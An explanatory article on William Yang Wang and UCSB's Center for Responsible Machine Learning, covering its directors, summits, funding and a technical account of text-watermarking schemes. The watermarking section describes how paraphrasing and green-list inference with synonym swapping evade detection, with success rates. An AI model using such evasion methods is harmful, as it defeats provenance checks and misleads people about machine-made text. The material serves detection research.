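# William Yang Wang and the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning

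## What is the Center for Responsible Machine Learning, and what was William Wang's part in it?

The Center for Responsible Machine Learning (CRML) is a research center at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). The computer scientist William Yang Wang opened it in October 2019 and led it for at least its first five years. Yu-Xiang Wang, who works on the statistical theory of machine learning, was co-director for part of that time. By late 2025 the director was Xin (Eric) Wang, a former doctoral student of William Wang.

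In machine learning, a program learns from data how to make predictions or decisions, instead of following rules that a person wrote in advance. Responsible machine learning means building and studying such systems with attention to their effects on people, such as unfairness or loss of privacy, as well as to their accuracy. For example, a model that screens loan applications might predict defaults well on average and still turn down too many sound applicants from one group. In an article on William Wang's research, UC Santa Barbara listed bias alongside more technical hazards, such as models based on too little data or on fake data. The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning has a longer list of concerns, including fairness, privacy and energy use.

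William Wang works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. On his homepage, *William Wang*, he lists large language models first among his interests. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models.

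Wang earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University with a dissertation on drawing inferences from large knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. He joined UCSB as a professor in 2016 and has directed its NLP Group since then. In 2019, the year the center opened, he took up the Mellichamp chair in artificial intelligence, an endowed professorship.

### The launch in October 2019

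The center opened on October 4, 2019, with a one-day workshop, the first Responsible Machine Learning Summit. A week later, UC Santa Barbara (2019) published a one-sentence notice crediting William Wang with the launch. UC Santa Barbara's *Leading the Charge* gave a fuller account at the end of the month and called it his center.

William Wang organized the event, which more than 120 students, faculty, business leaders and invited guests attended. Omer Reingold, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the opening keynote on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions can treat people unfairly and how to prevent that. Lucila Ohno-Machado, who chaired the biomedical informatics department at UC San Diego Health, gave the closing talk on protecting the privacy of biomedical data. Researchers from Facebook, Google, Intel, Amazon and the health data company Evidation Health sat on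 an industry panel with two UCSB engineering professors.

Wang gave reasons for the center that concerned both society and the university. He told UCSB that researchers need to understand better "the mutual influence between society and machine learning". He said he was personally interested in improving people's quality of life by learning which social factors to consider when building an algorithm, and he named fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. He also said the center would help UCSB "establish itself as a leader" in machine learning and AI research, which fits the center's later summits on materials science and AI agents.

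Chancellor Henry T. Yang, who welcomed the guests, described the center more broadly, saying that it "bridges engineering, the social sciences and the humanities" to put machine learning on a new ethical footing. That was a generous description of the first day. The university named fourteen speakers and panelists, but identified only one as a social scientist, the communication professor Joe Walther, and none as a humanities scholar. Yang was describing an aim, though, and the center later recruited in that direction. The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Affiliated Faculty* lists professors of English, art and Black studies among the engineers.

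### Founder, co-founder, director, co-director

UCSB's accounts of the founding credit William Wang alone. The center calls him "Founding Director" in its profile, *William Wang*, and UC Santa Barbara's computer science department used the same title in *Promotion*, its notice of his promotion to full professor in 2023.

Yu-Xiang Wang, however, writes in *Yu-Xiang Wang's Homepage* that he "co-founded" the center while he was on the UCSB faculty. UC San Diego, his present employer, uses the same sentence word for word in its profile, *Yu-Xiang Wang*, so the profile is hardly independent evidence. His claim is plausible, since he came to UCSB in 2018, the year before the launch, and spoke at the first summit. The center captions a photograph of that talk "CRML Co-Director Yu-Xiang Wang" in the news archive that includes UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *William Wang receives Karen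 Spärck Jones Award* (2023). The photograph accompanies an item dated October 30, 2019, although somebody could have written the caption later. Most likely, William Wang started the center and ran it, with Yu-Xiang Wang working alongside him from the beginning or close to it.

A smaller puzzle is why William Wang himself is sometimes listed as "Co-Director". The Santa Barbara Independent's *What is Responsible AI?*, a notice for a public talk he gave in January 2022, lists him as co-director of both the NLP group and the center. So does a biography from UC Santa Barbara's linguistics department. The biography includes an award he announced in December 2022 and lists him as an associate professor, a rank he held until August 2023, so it was probably written between those dates.

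This was almost certainly not a demotion. UC Santa Barbara's *Promotions*, a computer science department notice about two other professors, called Yu-Xiang Wang co-director of the center and Lei Li co-director of the NLP group. Each body therefore had two heads, and "co-director" fairly described William Wang's role in both. In the same period, UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research at UC Santa Barbara*, the program for a campus research day on October 7, 2022, listed him as "Director", and Amazon Science called him director when it quoted him on a company gift to the center.

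### The change of director

William Wang still represented the center publicly in the autumn of 2024. According to the agenda for UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Responsible Machine Learning Summit 2024*, on October 18, he was to introduce the day's goals with Stephen Wilson and chair one of the four keynotes, with Wilson chairing the other three. In February 2025, Nenni (2025), in *CEO Interview with Dr. William Wang of Alpha Design AI*, introduced him to semiconductor industry readers as director of the NLP group and the center. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that he held the post at that time, because interviewees often supply such introductions themselves and old ones get reused.

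His successor, Xin (Eric) Wang, came from his own research group. Xin Wang finished his PhD at UCSB in 2020, taught at UC Santa Cruz, and works on AI agents that combine language with vision and act in the world. UCSB introduced him as a returning assistant professor on May 21, 2025, in an interview, Natera (2025), *Q & A With New COE Faculty*. He named William Wang and Yuan-Fang Wang as his two doctoral advisers and said he was excited about reconnecting with them. Asked why his work would flourish at UCSB, he mentioned the campus's Mind and Machine Intelligence Initiative but not the center.

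Xin (Eric) Wang was the center's director by late November 2025, according to a profile from the university's energy institute, UC Santa Barbara's *Xin (Eric) Wang*. The center gives him the same title in an undated profile, UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Eric Wang*, as does the College of Engineering in UC Santa Barbara's *New AI Speaker Series Features Engineering Faculty Members*, published on April 2, 2026. Neither the university nor the center seems to have announced the change of director or given a reason for it. It probably happened between May and November 2025, since the university was only just introducing him as a new faculty member in May.

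Official pages contradict each other about who directs the center because several are out of date. In November 2026, William Wang's homepage still listed him as director, "2019-present", but this is weak evidence. The same page placed his former student Xin (Eric) Wang at UC Santa Cruz, a job Xin Wang had left by then. It also listed William Wang as director of the Mind and Machine Intelligence Initiative from 2019 to the present, whereas the October 2022 program listed the psychologist Miguel Eckstein in that post (the two may have shared it). UC Santa Barbara's *William Wang*, a College of Engineering page, still called him the center's director in September 2026. But most of its text closely follows the center's own old description of his research, so the title may well date from the same period.

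Yu-Xiang Wang's entry is even more out of date. The center's page *Yu-Xiang Wang* still lists him as co-director and a UCSB associate professor. He dates his UCSB years from 2018 to 2023, taught his last course there in fall 2023, and posted in March 2024 that he had transferred to UC San Diego. He has continued his research there on watermarking, the hidden marking of machine-made text. His co-directorship must have lapsed in practice by March 2024, about twenty months before Xin (Eric) Wang's first known listing as director. William Wang presumably ran the center without a co-director for much of that gap.

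| Date | Person | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Yu-Xiang Wang | Co-Director (photo caption) | UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning |
| January 2020 | William Wang | Director (photo caption) | UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning |
| January 2022 | William Wang | Co-Director | Santa Barbara Independent |
| October 2022 | William Wang | Director | UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning |
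| 2023 | William Wang | Founding director | UC Santa Barbara |
| February 2025 | William Wang | Director | Nenni |
| By November 2025 | Xin (Eric) Wang | Director | UC Santa Barbara |
| January 2026 | William Wang | Founding Director | UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning |
| January 2026 | Yu-Xiang Wang | Co-Director (out of date) | UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning |
| April 2026 | Xin (Eric) Wang | Director | UC Santa Barbara |
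| November 2026 | William Wang | Director, "2019-present" (out of date) | William Wang |

### William Wang's tie to the center since then

William Wang was already running a company when the directorship changed hands. He founded ChipAgents in 2024 in Goleta, the city next to the campus, and is its chief executive. The firm, also known as Alpha Design AI, sells AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to engineers who design computer chips and check the designs for errors. It raised $21 million in October 2025, $50 million in February 2026 and $60 million that July, bringing its total funding to about $134 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*. The company had about 46 employees in February and reported that more than 120 semiconductor companies were using its product by mid-2026, according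 to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *ChipAgents keeps venture capital dollars flowing* (2026). Wang told the same newspaper that he had always been "a builder", and that starting a university group and starting a company both came down to using new ideas to make an impact.

Nobody involved seems to have said publicly that the company pulled him away from the center, though the timing fits. Nenni's introduction of February 2025 described him as directing the center. Eleven months later, the introduction in Nenni (2026), *2026 Outlook with William Wang of ChipAgents.ai*, covers his professorship, his awards and his roughly 250 articles, but doesn't mention the center.

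William Wang's visible connection to the center is now through his company, ChipAgents. On January 23, 2026, the center held a summit on AI agents. Wang was not among the six organizers, who included Xin (Eric) Wang and Eckstein, but ChipAgents was a sponsor. The program, UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *CRML Agentic AI Summit 2026*, lists Zackary Glazewski, a founding engineer at ChipAgents, as the speaker for one of three short industry talks. The university's announcement, UC Santa Barbara's *Shaping the Next Frontier of AI* (2026), lists the company under its other name, Alpha Design AI, which makes the link easy to miss.

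Three of the five outside sponsors, including ChipAgents, have a tie to the founding director or the current one. Xin (Eric) Wang is head of research at the second, Simular, a startup that builds agents to operate people's computers. Simular's chief executive spoke in the same session. The third, the venture capital firm ScOp, is an investor in ChipAgents. Young companies had a clear reason to sponsor the summit, since Xin (Eric) Wang told students beforehand that many of the speakers and sponsors were looking to hire.

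The organizers may at first have planned a larger part in the day for William Wang. UC Santa Barbara's computer science department posted a version of the program in which he and Xin (Eric) Wang were to introduce the summit's goals together. The center's version lists Eckstein instead of him. The department's version seems to be earlier, since it lacks most of the talk titles and has no slot for the physicist Michel Devoret, whom the university was advertising as a speaker the day before the event.

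He was still at the university in September 2026, when the College of Engineering listed him as a professor and holder of the Mellichamp chair. That month he was also due to speak at SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry conference in Taipei. The organizers' *Prof. William Wang* lists his company first, then his chair at UCSB, and then the center, as something he "founded".

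## What does the center say it is for, and what has it done?

According to its home page, the Center for Responsible Machine Learning exists to do advanced research in four fields (computer vision, natural language processing, machine learning and AI in general), and it pays particular attention to their effects on society. It lists its main interests as fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability, and a range of ethical, policy, legal and energy-efficiency issues. It hopes to become an "indispensable locus of innovation".

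Much of this wording probably came from William Wang. He listed the same four research fields, and the same ethical, legal, policy and energy issues, in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB's Center for Responsible Machine Learning Announces Distinguished Lecture Series* (2020). The statement's third sentence appears in Amazon Science's *Amazon gift supports studies in responsible AI at University of California*, apparently from late 2021. So the statement seems older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

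The center doesn't define its six main terms there. In ordinary use they mean roughly this:

- Fairness: the system does not disadvantage people because of attributes such as race or gender.
- Bias: the system's outputs or errors lean consistently for or against some group.
- Privacy: personal information stays out of reach of people with no right to it, including anyone who questions the finished model.
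- Transparency: the makers disclose what data they used, what the system can do and where it fails.
- Explainability: people can understand how the inputs affect the output, such as which factors lowered a credit score.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or organization answers for the system's decisions and has to put mistakes right.

The credit score example comes from Alex Mei, in *Responsible AI at UC Santa Barbara*, a set of course slides from about 2023. Mei was a UCSB computer science student who wrote several papers with William Wang. The slides carry the department's name, so they are not a statement by the center. Mei warns that "transparency" has so many meanings that people discussing it misunderstand each other.

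Neither "safety" nor "trustworthy" appears in the center's mission statement. Mei's definition of responsible AI includes all six of the center's main terms and adds two, trust and safety. Part of the lecture covered safety in a fairly narrow sense, meaning whether text could get somebody physically hurt, such as advice to throw cold water on boiling oil. When researchers tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on such advice, it classified 24% of the unsafe items as safe. William Wang co-authored the underlying work. The words are therefore more likely missing because of the statement's age than because people around the center didn't study safety.

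### William Wang's account of bias

In January 2022, before a public online talk called "What is Responsible AI", William Wang explained how bias gets into a model. He told Leachman (2022), in *Getting a Read on Responsible AI*, that the main difficulty comes from training on "limited samples from history". A system trained on such data may pick up protected variables, which are personal attributes that should not affect its decision, and then produce biased outputs. He added that once people use the system, the rich may get richer.

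An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 980 to people in group A and only 20 to people in group B. The true default rate is 10% in both groups. In the records, 98 borrowers in group A defaulted, or 10%, but so did 4 of the 20 in group B, or 20%. With only 20 loans, four or more defaults would occur by chance about 13% of the time. A model that doesn't adjust for the small sample will predict twice the risk for group B. If the bank turns down anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it will turn down everyone in group B.

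The bank might never notice its error. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants come in the same proportions and would default at the true rate. The bank approves all 980 people in group A, of whom 882 repay. It refuses all 20 in group B, of whom 18 would have repaid and 2 would not. That makes 884 correct decisions, against 900 if the bank had approved everybody. Overall accuracy is only 1.6 percentage points lower, but group B has lost all access to credit, while people in group A keep borrowing to buy homes and start businesses. Because the bank makes no new loans to group B, it never collects the records it would need to find and correct the error.

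Deleting the "group" column from the records may not reduce bias much, since other details can stand in for it. *Responsible AI*, a textbook chapter, describes a loan model trained only on data from high-income neighborhoods that could disadvantage applicants from poorer ones. Such a model could do harm even without data on anyone's race or income.

William Wang answered that researchers should define fairness and measure, detect and reduce bias, as well as work on accuracy. Even defining fairness is contentious. He gave income as an example of a protected variable, alongside gender and race, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask whether an applicant earns enough to repay. Mei treats the choice of what information is fair to use as a policy question, and notes that constraints on a model may reduce its performance. In the loan example, the fairer rule is also the more accurate one, but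 that may not hold in other cases.

### Summits and lectures

The center's most regular public activity is its one-day summit, which it has held seven times since 2019, with none in 2025. The themes below come from the center's *Responsible Machine Learning Summit*, and the sponsors come from each event's program or announcement.

| Date | Theme | Sponsors from outside the university |
|---|---|---|
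| October 2019 | Launch of the center | Not stated |
| October 2020 | AI and COVID-19 | AppFolio, Amazon Alexa, Evidation Health |
| October 2021 | AI and social good | Amazon |
| October 2022 | AI research at UCSB | Amazon Alexa AI, AppFolio, ScOp |
| October 2023 | Responsible generative AI | SAP, ScOp |
| October 2024 | AI and materials | Megagon Labs |
| January 2026 | AI agents | ScOp, ChipAgents, Simular, Megagon Labs, Oracle |

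The early summits reflected the center's concern with society. In 2020 the speakers covered epidemic forecasting, vaccine design and contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met). According to the center's *2020 Responsible Machine Learning Summit*, one talk was about how good a tracing app must be before anyone encourages the public to use it, and another was about the ethics of tracing.

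Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, used part of his opening keynote at the COVID-19 summit to defend AI, quoting a colleague's remark that it is "the absence of AI technologies that is already killing people" (UC Santa Barbara, *UCSB Hosts Summit on How AI Can Help End COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020). William Wang reported 275 guests on Zoom, "nearly quadruple" the previous year's number, but the university had counted more than 120 people at the launch, so the audience had more likely about doubled.

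The 2021 meeting was the broadest. The Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* lists talks on fair public health programs, tools for frontline health workers and wildlife conservation, plus a panel on public policy and corporate responsibility.

In 2022 the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning turned to the campus's own researchers for speakers. Four spoke on the foundations of machine learning and five on science and engineering. The session on the arts, humanities and social sciences had two speakers, a linguist and a professor of technology management. The subject in 2023 was generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), and the center's *Responsible Machine Learning Summit 2023* lists copyright, abuse of the technology and human alignment among the topics.

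The two most recent summits focused much more on what AI can do. The 2024 summit was about using AI to discover and design materials, including battery materials. The center promised discussion of "responsible innovation", but none of the talk titles it published concerned fairness, privacy or the center's other main topics (two of the four keynotes had no title yet).

The 2026 program was more mixed. UC Santa Barbara said in advance that speakers would address ethical and societal responsibilities as well as the technology. Diyi Yang of Stanford spoke on whether AI should automate people's work or augment it, but there were also keynotes on training agents and on quantum circuits. This change of emphasis might surprise someone who knew the center only from its name, but it doesn't contradict the mission statement, whose first sentence is about advancing AI research in general.

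A separate series of distinguished lectures followed the center's main topics more closely. William Wang wanted technical talks about solutions, and seven speakers gave them between January 2020 and April 2023, according to the center's *Distinguished Lectures*. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft and Cynthia Rudin of Duke both spoke about making models intelligible. Rudin discussed scoring systems, which are models simple enough for a person to follow. Thorsten Joachims of Cornell spoke about fair recommendations from biased data. Adam Smith of Boston University asked when a model has to memorize its training data, which matters for privacy because a model that has memorized a phone number may reveal it to a stranger.

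The other three lectures fit the center's mission statement less closely. Kai-Fu Lee, of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, discussed AI and the future. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia spoke about language models "that lie" when they summarize documents, a problem of truthfulness that the statement doesn't mention. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas opened the series with robots that learn language through conversation. William Wang included that lecture because he thought machines must understand the world and have common sense before responsible machine learning is possible. This is debatable, since developers can make a loan model fairer without giving it common sense.

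UC Santa Barbara also announced a lecture by Dan Roth of the University of Pennsylvania for February 2020. The center's later list does not include him, so the lecture probably never took place.

### Money from Amazon and Evidation Health

The center received money early on from companies that had sent speakers to its launch, although one criticism of responsible AI that Mei collected is that "there is no money in the field".

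Amazon seems to have given twice. *Teaming for Technology* (Leachman, 2020) reported the first gift in November 2020. That gift paid for one graduate fellowship in computer science and four in statistics, and supported the COVID-19 summit and lectures. The second, from about late 2021, again paid for one computer science fellowship and four smaller "top-off" fellowships in statistics, and added a one-year scholarship to promote diversity among computer science undergraduates. It also supported a summit. Amazon Science listed wildlife protection and social justice among the summit's topics, which fits only the 2021 meeting. Both announcements called the gift "substantial" without giving an amount. Much of the money went through the two departments, so not all of it should be counted as the center's budget.

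One beneficiary was Sharon Levy, a doctoral student of William Wang. Jong wrote in *Congratulations to Ph.D. student Sharon Levy for her research funding from Amazon!* that she was studying fairness and bias at the time. Levy says her Amazon Alexa AI Fellowship ran from 2020 to 2022, so it probably drew on both gifts. She told Amazon that the support gave her freedom to focus on her research and flexibility in her projects, and that she valued its scientists' feedback.

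In January 2021, the Center for Responsible Machine Learning announced that Evidation Health, a California company that studies health through data from apps and wearable devices, had become a founding member. Luca Foschini, who co-founded the company and has a UCSB doctorate, told UC Santa Barbara that one of the first joint projects would be to develop efficient methods of differential privacy for such data. He called a person's health data a "unique fingerprint" whose detail makes it useful for personalized medicine but hard to share with other researchers without revealing the person's identity.

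Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomized method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, for example, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. Researchers usually achieve this by adding random noise to their results. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise, which makes the results less accurate. The hard part is therefore keeping health data useful. The center's news items, which run to February 2023, include no finding from the project, although the partners may have published one elsewhere.

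### How independent is the center?

Both Amazon and UCSB called the company's money a gift. Under UC Santa Barbara's *Gifts, Grants, Contracts, and Sponsorships Determinations* (2012), a gift generally comes without contractual requirements, and the donor cannot take it back. When a company wants deliverables or to review papers before publication, the university generally treats the money as a grant or contract. If UCSB classified Amazon's money as a gift, the company probably had no formal say over what the students published.

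The press announcements don't establish how the university classified it. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), a later policy for all campuses, cautions that corporations may call something a gift while requiring deliverables. Even a real gift can still allow softer influence, since UCSB lets donors offer non-binding advice, choose the research area they support and get help finding interns and future employees.

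Amazon had an office of more than 150 people in Santa Barbara working on the knowledge used by its voice assistant, Alexa, and an Amazon vice president told Leachman that the university would help the company reach "world-class talent". The chair of statistics said that all of the funded projects in that department connected to Amazon initiatives. William Wang hoped to work on knowledge graphs, information extraction and dialog systems, all of which a voice assistant needs. This suggests that the company's needs and the students' topics overlapped a good deal, but it doesn't mean that Amazon distorted anyone's findings. Levy's account of her freedom is some evidence that Amazon didn't control the research, though it appeared in Amazon's own publicity.

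Sponsors have also spoken at the summit. In 2020, the speakers included Foschini and an AppFolio executive, whose companies sponsored the event. By 2026, four of the five outside sponsors had a speaker, and all three of the short industry talks went to sponsors, according to the program from the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning. Two of those companies are the directors' own: William Wang's ChipAgents and Simular, which UC Santa Barbara's *The Future of AI is Agentic* (2026) calls Xin (Eric) Wang's startup. That is a more direct conflict of interest than the Amazon gifts, even if the talks were short and the organizers named the sponsors openly. The rules on gifts don't resolve it, because the University of California covers conflicts of interest in separate policies.

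### The affiliated faculty

In January 2026 the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning listed 64 affiliated faculty, including William Wang. Computer science had 19 and electrical and computer engineering had 10, together nearly half. Six were statisticians and four were in communication. The rest came from fields including mathematics, environmental science, political science and linguistics, and seven of them worked in art, media arts, English, film, German and Slavic studies, or Black studies. The center's summits have usually covered a narrower range of fields.

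The center also has ties to five other campus bodies, which it lists in *Affiliated Projects and Centers*. Two of them, the Center for Black Studies Research and the Institute for Energy Efficiency, match two of the center's less technical-sounding goals.

Affiliated professors keep their posts in their own departments, and being listed as an affiliate doesn't show that the Center for Responsible Machine Learning pays for or directs their research. The center has celebrated awards that its affiliates won from other organizations. Michael Beyeler, for example, won $1.5 million from the National Institutes of Health for work on a visual prosthesis, and Timothy Sherwood and Sharon Tettegah won a Google award for a plan to support computing in Black studies research. Some affiliates have taken part in the center's own work. Haewon Jeong, an electrical engineer, spoke at the 2023 summit on how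 preparing data differently can make predictions fairer.

The list is also partly out of date. It leaves out Xin (Eric) Wang, who was already the director, and still includes Yu-Xiang Wang, who had moved to UC San Diego. It lists Sam Daly, a mechanical engineer, as an associate professor, although the center's program listed Daly as a full professor in October 2022. It also omits Shiyu Chang and Yao Qin, who closed the 2023 summit, and Yuheng Bu and Murphy Niu, who helped organize the 2026 summit.

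## What watermarking research did the center's faculty do, and how does it work?

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text or images that lets a detector identify them as machine-made. The main watermarking research by people at the center came from its co-director, Yu-Xiang Wang, working with Lei Li and their doctoral student Xuandong Zhao. William Wang did not co-author it.

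### Who wrote the papers

*Xuandong Zhao*, a student web page last updated in May 2023, lists Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li as Zhao's advisers and includes watermarking papers Zhao wrote with both of them from 2022 onward. The earliest is about protecting a model's owner against rivals who train a copy on the model's outputs. Zhao, Li and Yu-Xiang Wang wrote two later papers about recognizing AI-written text, one in 2023 with Prabhanjan Ananth and one in 2024.

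ML Anthology's *Zhao, Xuandong* lists 29 publications, some of them workshop and conference versions of the same paper. William Wang co-wrote only one of these works, which is about jailbreaks (attacks that make a safety-trained model give answers it was trained to refuse). In 2023 he and Linda Petzold, who is also affiliated with the center, helped develop DNA-GPT, which addresses the related problem of detecting AI text that carries no watermark.

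The watermarking papers can't easily be called the center's research, because both text papers list the authors' universities as their affiliations, not the center. The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning lists Yu-Xiang Wang as an affiliate, along with Giovanni Vigna, who co-wrote a paper on image watermarks. It doesn't list Ananth or Li, but Li had moved to Carnegie Mellon by February 2024 and may have been on an older list.

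### The fixed green list

Detectors like DNA-GPT look for traces of machine style. They can fail when the subject or the prompt changes, and some wrongly flag essays by non-native English speakers. OpenAI shut down its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Watermarked text is easier to detect because the model's owner deliberately put a signal in it, and the detector only has to recognize text from that one model.

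Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, planted it by adjusting the model's scores. Before each token, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ(v), and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = e^ℓ(v) / Σ_w e^ℓ(w)

The method works like this:

1. The owner uses a secret key to put a random share γ of the vocabulary on a green list. All other tokens are red. The list stays the same for every position in every text.
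2. At each step, the software adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
3. It then picks the next token from the new probabilities in the usual way.

The bonus raises the green tokens' total probability from P to e^δP / (1 + (e^δ − 1)P). With δ = 2, a probability of 50% becomes 88%. But when the model is writing out the alphabet, nearly all the probability is on the next letter. If that letter is red and the green tokens share only 0.1%, the bonus raises their share to only 0.7%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where the model has several plausible next words.

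The detector needs the green list and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens, G, among the n tokens in the text and computes

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

A writer who doesn't know the list will use about γn green tokens, which gives a z near 0. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If there are 140, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, and a detector with a threshold of 4 would call the text watermarked. If every token were an independent coin flip, a z above 4 would occur about 3 times in 100,000.

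Tokens in real text are not independent, because writers repeat words. If a soccer commentator says "goal" 200 times, the transcript has either 200 green tokens from that word or none. The proven limit on false alarms therefore depends on how varied the text is.

### How many edits can it survive?

In the example, the text stays above the threshold as long as it has at least 129 green tokens. Replacing any 11 tokens can turn at most 11 green ones red, which leaves at least 129 and a z of at least 4.1, so the detector is still certain to catch the text. A twelfth replacement could lower z to 3.96, which is below the threshold.

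Zhao and colleagues simplified a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. The basic form of that scheme uses the previous token to make a new green list for each position. Replacing one token can therefore reduce the green count by two, because the next token is then checked against a different list. Under this scheme, the example is sure to stay detectable after at most 5 replacements, since six could remove 12 green tokens. This is why Zhao and colleagues called the fixed list twice as robust to edits.

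The guarantee in their printed theorem is slightly too strong. The theorem leaves out the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) that appears in the definition of z, so with γ = 0.5 the limit on how far z can fall should be twice as large. The comparison between the two schemes still holds, because the same factor is missing from both theorems.

In practice, most editors would need to change far more than 11 tokens, because they wouldn't know which ones were green. In the example, 70% of the tokens are green, and about half of any blindly chosen replacements would be green too. Each replacement removes only 0.2 green tokens on average, so hiding the watermark would take nearly 60 replacements.

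Rewriting the whole text is a more serious threat, and the theorem offers little protection against it, since a paraphrase can change most of the tokens and keep the meaning. The researchers tested this by having LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, continue Wikipedia passages and answer questions from Reddit, with the watermark set to δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. ChatGPT, the paraphrasing model DIPPER at two settings, and the summarizing model BART then rewrote the texts. The table gives the share of watermarked texts the detector still caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked ones.

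| Rewritten by | Fixed list, Wikipedia | Kirchenbauer's scheme, Wikipedia | Fixed list, Reddit | Kirchenbauer's scheme, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 56.5% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| DIPPER, milder | 72.9% | 38.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |
| DIPPER, stronger | 77.7% | 49.0% | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| BART | 59.0% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 45.7% |

The fixed list did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. But a single request to the 2023 version of ChatGPT still hid the watermark from the detector in more than half of the Reddit answers.

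Detection was very good when the text had not been rewritten. The researchers also tested two other small models, GPT2-XL and OPT-1.3B, on texts of 200 tokens. At a strict threshold of z = 6, they saw no false alarms and caught between 94% and 100% of watermarked texts, depending on the model and data. Detection depended heavily on the strength of the bonus, δ. In one test on the Wikipedia passages, they caught 58% of the texts at that threshold with δ = 1 and 99.8% with δ = 2.

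The bonus could make the writing worse. The paper proves that it changes no token's probability by more than a factor of e^δ, which is the same kind of guarantee as differential privacy, with δ in place of ε. At δ = 2 that factor is 7.4, so the proof alone is weak evidence that quality holds up. Human ratings are better evidence. Crowd workers scored 100 watermarked and 100 ordinary texts from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.665 for the watermarked texts and 3.660 for the ordinary ones.

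### The cost of keeping one list

A list that never changes is easier to discover. Anyone who collects enough of the model's text can look for words the model uses more often than people do and guess that those are green. They could then swap the green words for red synonyms, or add green words to a person's essay to make it look machine-written.

Zhao and colleagues tested the first of these attacks on their own watermark. They queried a watermarked LLaMA-13B 2,500 times, collected 700,000 tokens and compared the word frequencies with those in human writing. They could infer something about the green list but made many mistakes. Without the attack, watermarked text always scored higher than unwatermarked text. After a program replaced the suspected green words with dictionary synonyms, the watermarked text scored higher about 93% of the time. When the program used the real list, the figure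 fell to 84%.

The attack also made the text worse. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text (lower usually means more fluent), rose from 45 to about 190. The paper treats this as a sign that evasion is hard. But automatic dictionary synonyms are a crude tool, and a good language model could probably find red words that fit the sentence, so the result applies less to attackers now than to those in 2023.

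They also suggested changing the green list from time to time. That helps, but the owner must then check old texts against every past list. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that the more keys a detector accepts, the more likely ordinary text is to match one by accident.

### Aaronson's sampling watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, found a way to watermark text without favoring any fixed set of words. *WorldMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking, dates the scheme to 2022 and credits it to Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. They described it in talks and online rather than in a research paper.

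A language model uses random numbers to pick each token. Aaronson proposed replacing them with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but which anyone with the secret key can recompute. At each step, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a number r(v) between 0 and 1 for every candidate token v. It then picks the token with the largest value of r(v)^(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the model's probability for that token.

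Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. If the numbers are 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", the values are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the software writes "dog". If the number for "dog" had been 0.8, its value would have been 0.33 and the software would have written "cat". An unlikely token needs a very high number to be chosen, and across all possible keys the software chooses "dog" exactly 20% of the time.

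To check a text, the detector recomputes the numbers from the key and adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text. For text unrelated to the key, each token contributes 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because tokens with high numbers were more likely to be chosen. Over 200 tokens, unrelated text would average 200 and exceed about 234 only 1% of the time, provided that no short sequence of tokens repeats. If the model's uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely words, the watermarked text would average at least 340.

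Averaged over all keys, the scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, unlike the green list. But any single key determines every choice, so with the plain form of the scheme, a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice.

### Permute-and-Flip

In *Permute-and-Flip* (2024), Zhao, Li and Yu-Xiang Wang changed how the model picks tokens and built a watermark like Aaronson's into the new procedure. The procedure comes from differential privacy research, where McKenna and Sheldon introduced it in 2020.

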